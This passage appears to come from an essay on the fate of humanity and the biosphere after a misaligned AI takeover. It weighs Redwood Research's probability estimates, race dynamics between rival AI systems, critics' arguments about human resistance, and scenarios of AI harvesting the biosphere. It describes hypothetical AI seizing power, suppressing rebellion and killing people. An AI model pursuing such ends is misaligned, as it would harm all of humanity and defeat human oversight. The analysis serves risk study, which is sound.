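Energy use helps explain the order. Growing food under lamps turns perhaps 2% of the electricity into calories, so feeding eight billion people indoors would take around 40 terawatts. The sunlight reaching the Earth is more than 4,000 times that. An AI that moved everyone into shelters could use nearly all of the sunlight, along with the land, and would no longer have to keep the outside air breathable or the climate mild. A mind stored as software might not need food, air or farmland.

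But time probably matters more than energy. Greenblatt expects the delay to be the biggest drawback for an AI of keeping people alive, and thinks it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. To preserve the Earth, an AI would have to keep its industry here small and build in space sooner than it otherwise would. Nobody has worked out in detail how long that would take.

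### Why slight concern might fail

An AI might not leave the Earth alone even if doing so required only a billionth of its resources and it cared about the Earth a millionth as much as its main goal. An agent that cares slightly about something doesn't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to it. The earlier agent with a workshop valued a wild meadow as much as 15 paperclips, but stripped it to make 20 more.

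Whether the Earth would be spared depends on how much the AI would lose by taking the land and sunlight that forests or people need. A reader of Redwood Research's notes gave an example in which an AI loses 1 unit for every living person it kills, gains 1,000 from a star it uses itself, and gains 10 from a star it gives to people. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. Once everyone's survival was secure, it would leave them almost nothing else and never give them a star of their own, because it gains more from using a star itself.

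Keeping people alive could also come to require more resources. While the Earth is intact, it provides air, mild weather and fertile soil without any effort from an AI. If other machines were taking the planet apart, an AI would have to build people a shelter and supply everything in it. An AI that would have left people alone on an intact Earth might not use its resources to do that.

Impatience could also outweigh a slight concern. For an AI that values next year's results at 95% of this year's, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it plans to do by about 0.4%. That loss is over 200 million times the one part in 60 billion lost by an AI that cares only about the total it can eventually reach. But Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a slow takeover less attractive and the AI more willing to accept a deal with people.

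An AI might also fail to act on what it cares about. Large companies and governments rarely pursue small aims well when those aims need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because someone has to notice the opportunity, make a plan and stop other departments from getting in the way. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that a very capable AI would overlook people in this way, but doesn't rule it out.

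The main danger with competing systems is a race. An AI with no rivals loses one part in 60 billion by waiting a month. In the earlier growth example, an AI that paused for a month while an equal rival kept doubling ended up with 48.6% of the total rather than 50%. It lost nearly 3% of what it would otherwise have had, more than a billion times the loss for an AI with no rivals. A concern that would lead a singleton to spare the Earth could therefore be far too weak to lead either of two rivals to do so.

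If both rivals paused, each would again give up almost nothing, so even a small shared concern for the Earth could make a trustworthy agreement worthwhile. Without an agreement, one expansionist might be enough to start the race. Greenblatt notes that even if only some AI systems wanted to expand quickly, rapid expansion would still happen unless all the systems coordinated or the others fought to stop it.

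Christiano similarly thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Getting ahead by a few days would hardly change the total resources available to the systems, but it could greatly change each system's share.

### Putting numbers on it

Redwood Research's notes give rough probabilities for what would happen to people after an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. The figures don't measure how likely a takeover is. "Extinction" means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. People who agree to become software don't count as dead.

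Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. The motive might come from their own preferences, or from a deal with someone else who cares, such as aliens they expect to meet. Greenblatt also allows about a 15% chance that the motive would be there but wouldn't be enough, for reasons such as those above. Multiplying the chances of success gives

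0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

That leaves a little over a quarter of cases in which concern is absent or fails. Allowing for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI systems actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. If industry doesn't kill everyone, there is another 5% chance that the takeover itself will, for example because killing people makes it easier to win. Combining these with the 15% risk from industry gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, close to Greenblatt's overall estimate of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people would die on average, so the expected death toll is around half of humanity.

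Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The result depends heavily on the 85% chance given to the AI having at least slight concern. The reader who proposed the example about stars put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, the calculation gives only a 13% chance of sufficient concern. The answer depends on what goals training would leave in an AI that had already turned against its developers, so studying physics or the size of the galaxy can't settle it.

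### Would people stand by?

Levin, a critic of these estimates, argues that people would fight if they saw that machines might ruin the planet, for example by boiling the oceans. Either they would stop the AI before it became too strong, or it would kill them to remove the threat. Levin therefore thinks that a takeover would probably kill nearly everyone, and puts the expected death toll at around 89%.

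Levin argues that societies often hold out until their defences fail, and then suffer terrible losses. An army may protect a population until the army is beaten, and hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds. Levin also compares a takeover to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and of those that do kill someone, about half kill everybody on board. Few crashes kill about half the passengers, and Levin thinks few superintelligences would be dangerous enough to kill half of humanity but not all of it.

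People live in different places and could meet very different fates. The comparison with planes is therefore weak, because a plane's passengers all crash at the same moment. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and an AI's expansion might likewise destroy some regions long before others.

Levin's point about resistance is stronger, but it depends on when people lose the ability to resist. Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion apply after AI systems have taken effectively all power. By then those systems might control the weapons, factories and communications, and could stop a rebellion without killing most of the rebels. An AI only slightly stronger than people might not be able to do this. Greenblatt agrees that weaker systems would be more likely to kill large numbers of people during a takeover.

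If people resisted early and won, they might save the Earth. A long war might instead push the AI to build as fast as it could, and to destroy farms, ports and power stations it would otherwise have left standing.

### People without a planet

None of these estimates gives the chance that the biosphere would survive. Greenblatt explicitly allows for an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter, which would count as human survival. The chance of losing the biosphere after a takeover must be higher than the 15% chance that industry would kill all humans, and it could be much higher.

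In the early stages of expansion, an AI that wanted to keep people alive would have a reason to protect some of the natural world. Nobody has built shelters for eight billion people, so farms, rivers and a stable climate would be by far the easiest way to support them. This reason would weaken as industry grew, because shelters would become easy to build and the land and sunlight outside them would become useful for many more machines. An AI that cared only about human survival might protect the Earth for the first few doublings of industry and then move everyone indoors.

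The biosphere could also be worth taking for its own materials. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, AI systems that rule the world no longer need people to run the economy, and they harvest all living things, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based machines. Carbon alone would be a poor reason to do this, since limestone and similar rocks contain around 100,000 times as much carbon as living things. But plants, unlike limestone, can be burned for fuel, so a system that wanted to act quickly might use them first.

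An AI would save the biosphere only if it cared about wild places themselves or about people's wish to live among them. Even then, slight concern might not be enough, because storing genomes takes fewer resources than preserving habitats, just as storing minds takes fewer than keeping people alive. The genomes of the roughly two million named species would take up about two million gigabytes, a small part of one data centre's storage. An AI that valued species only as information could keep that record and use the forests for something else.
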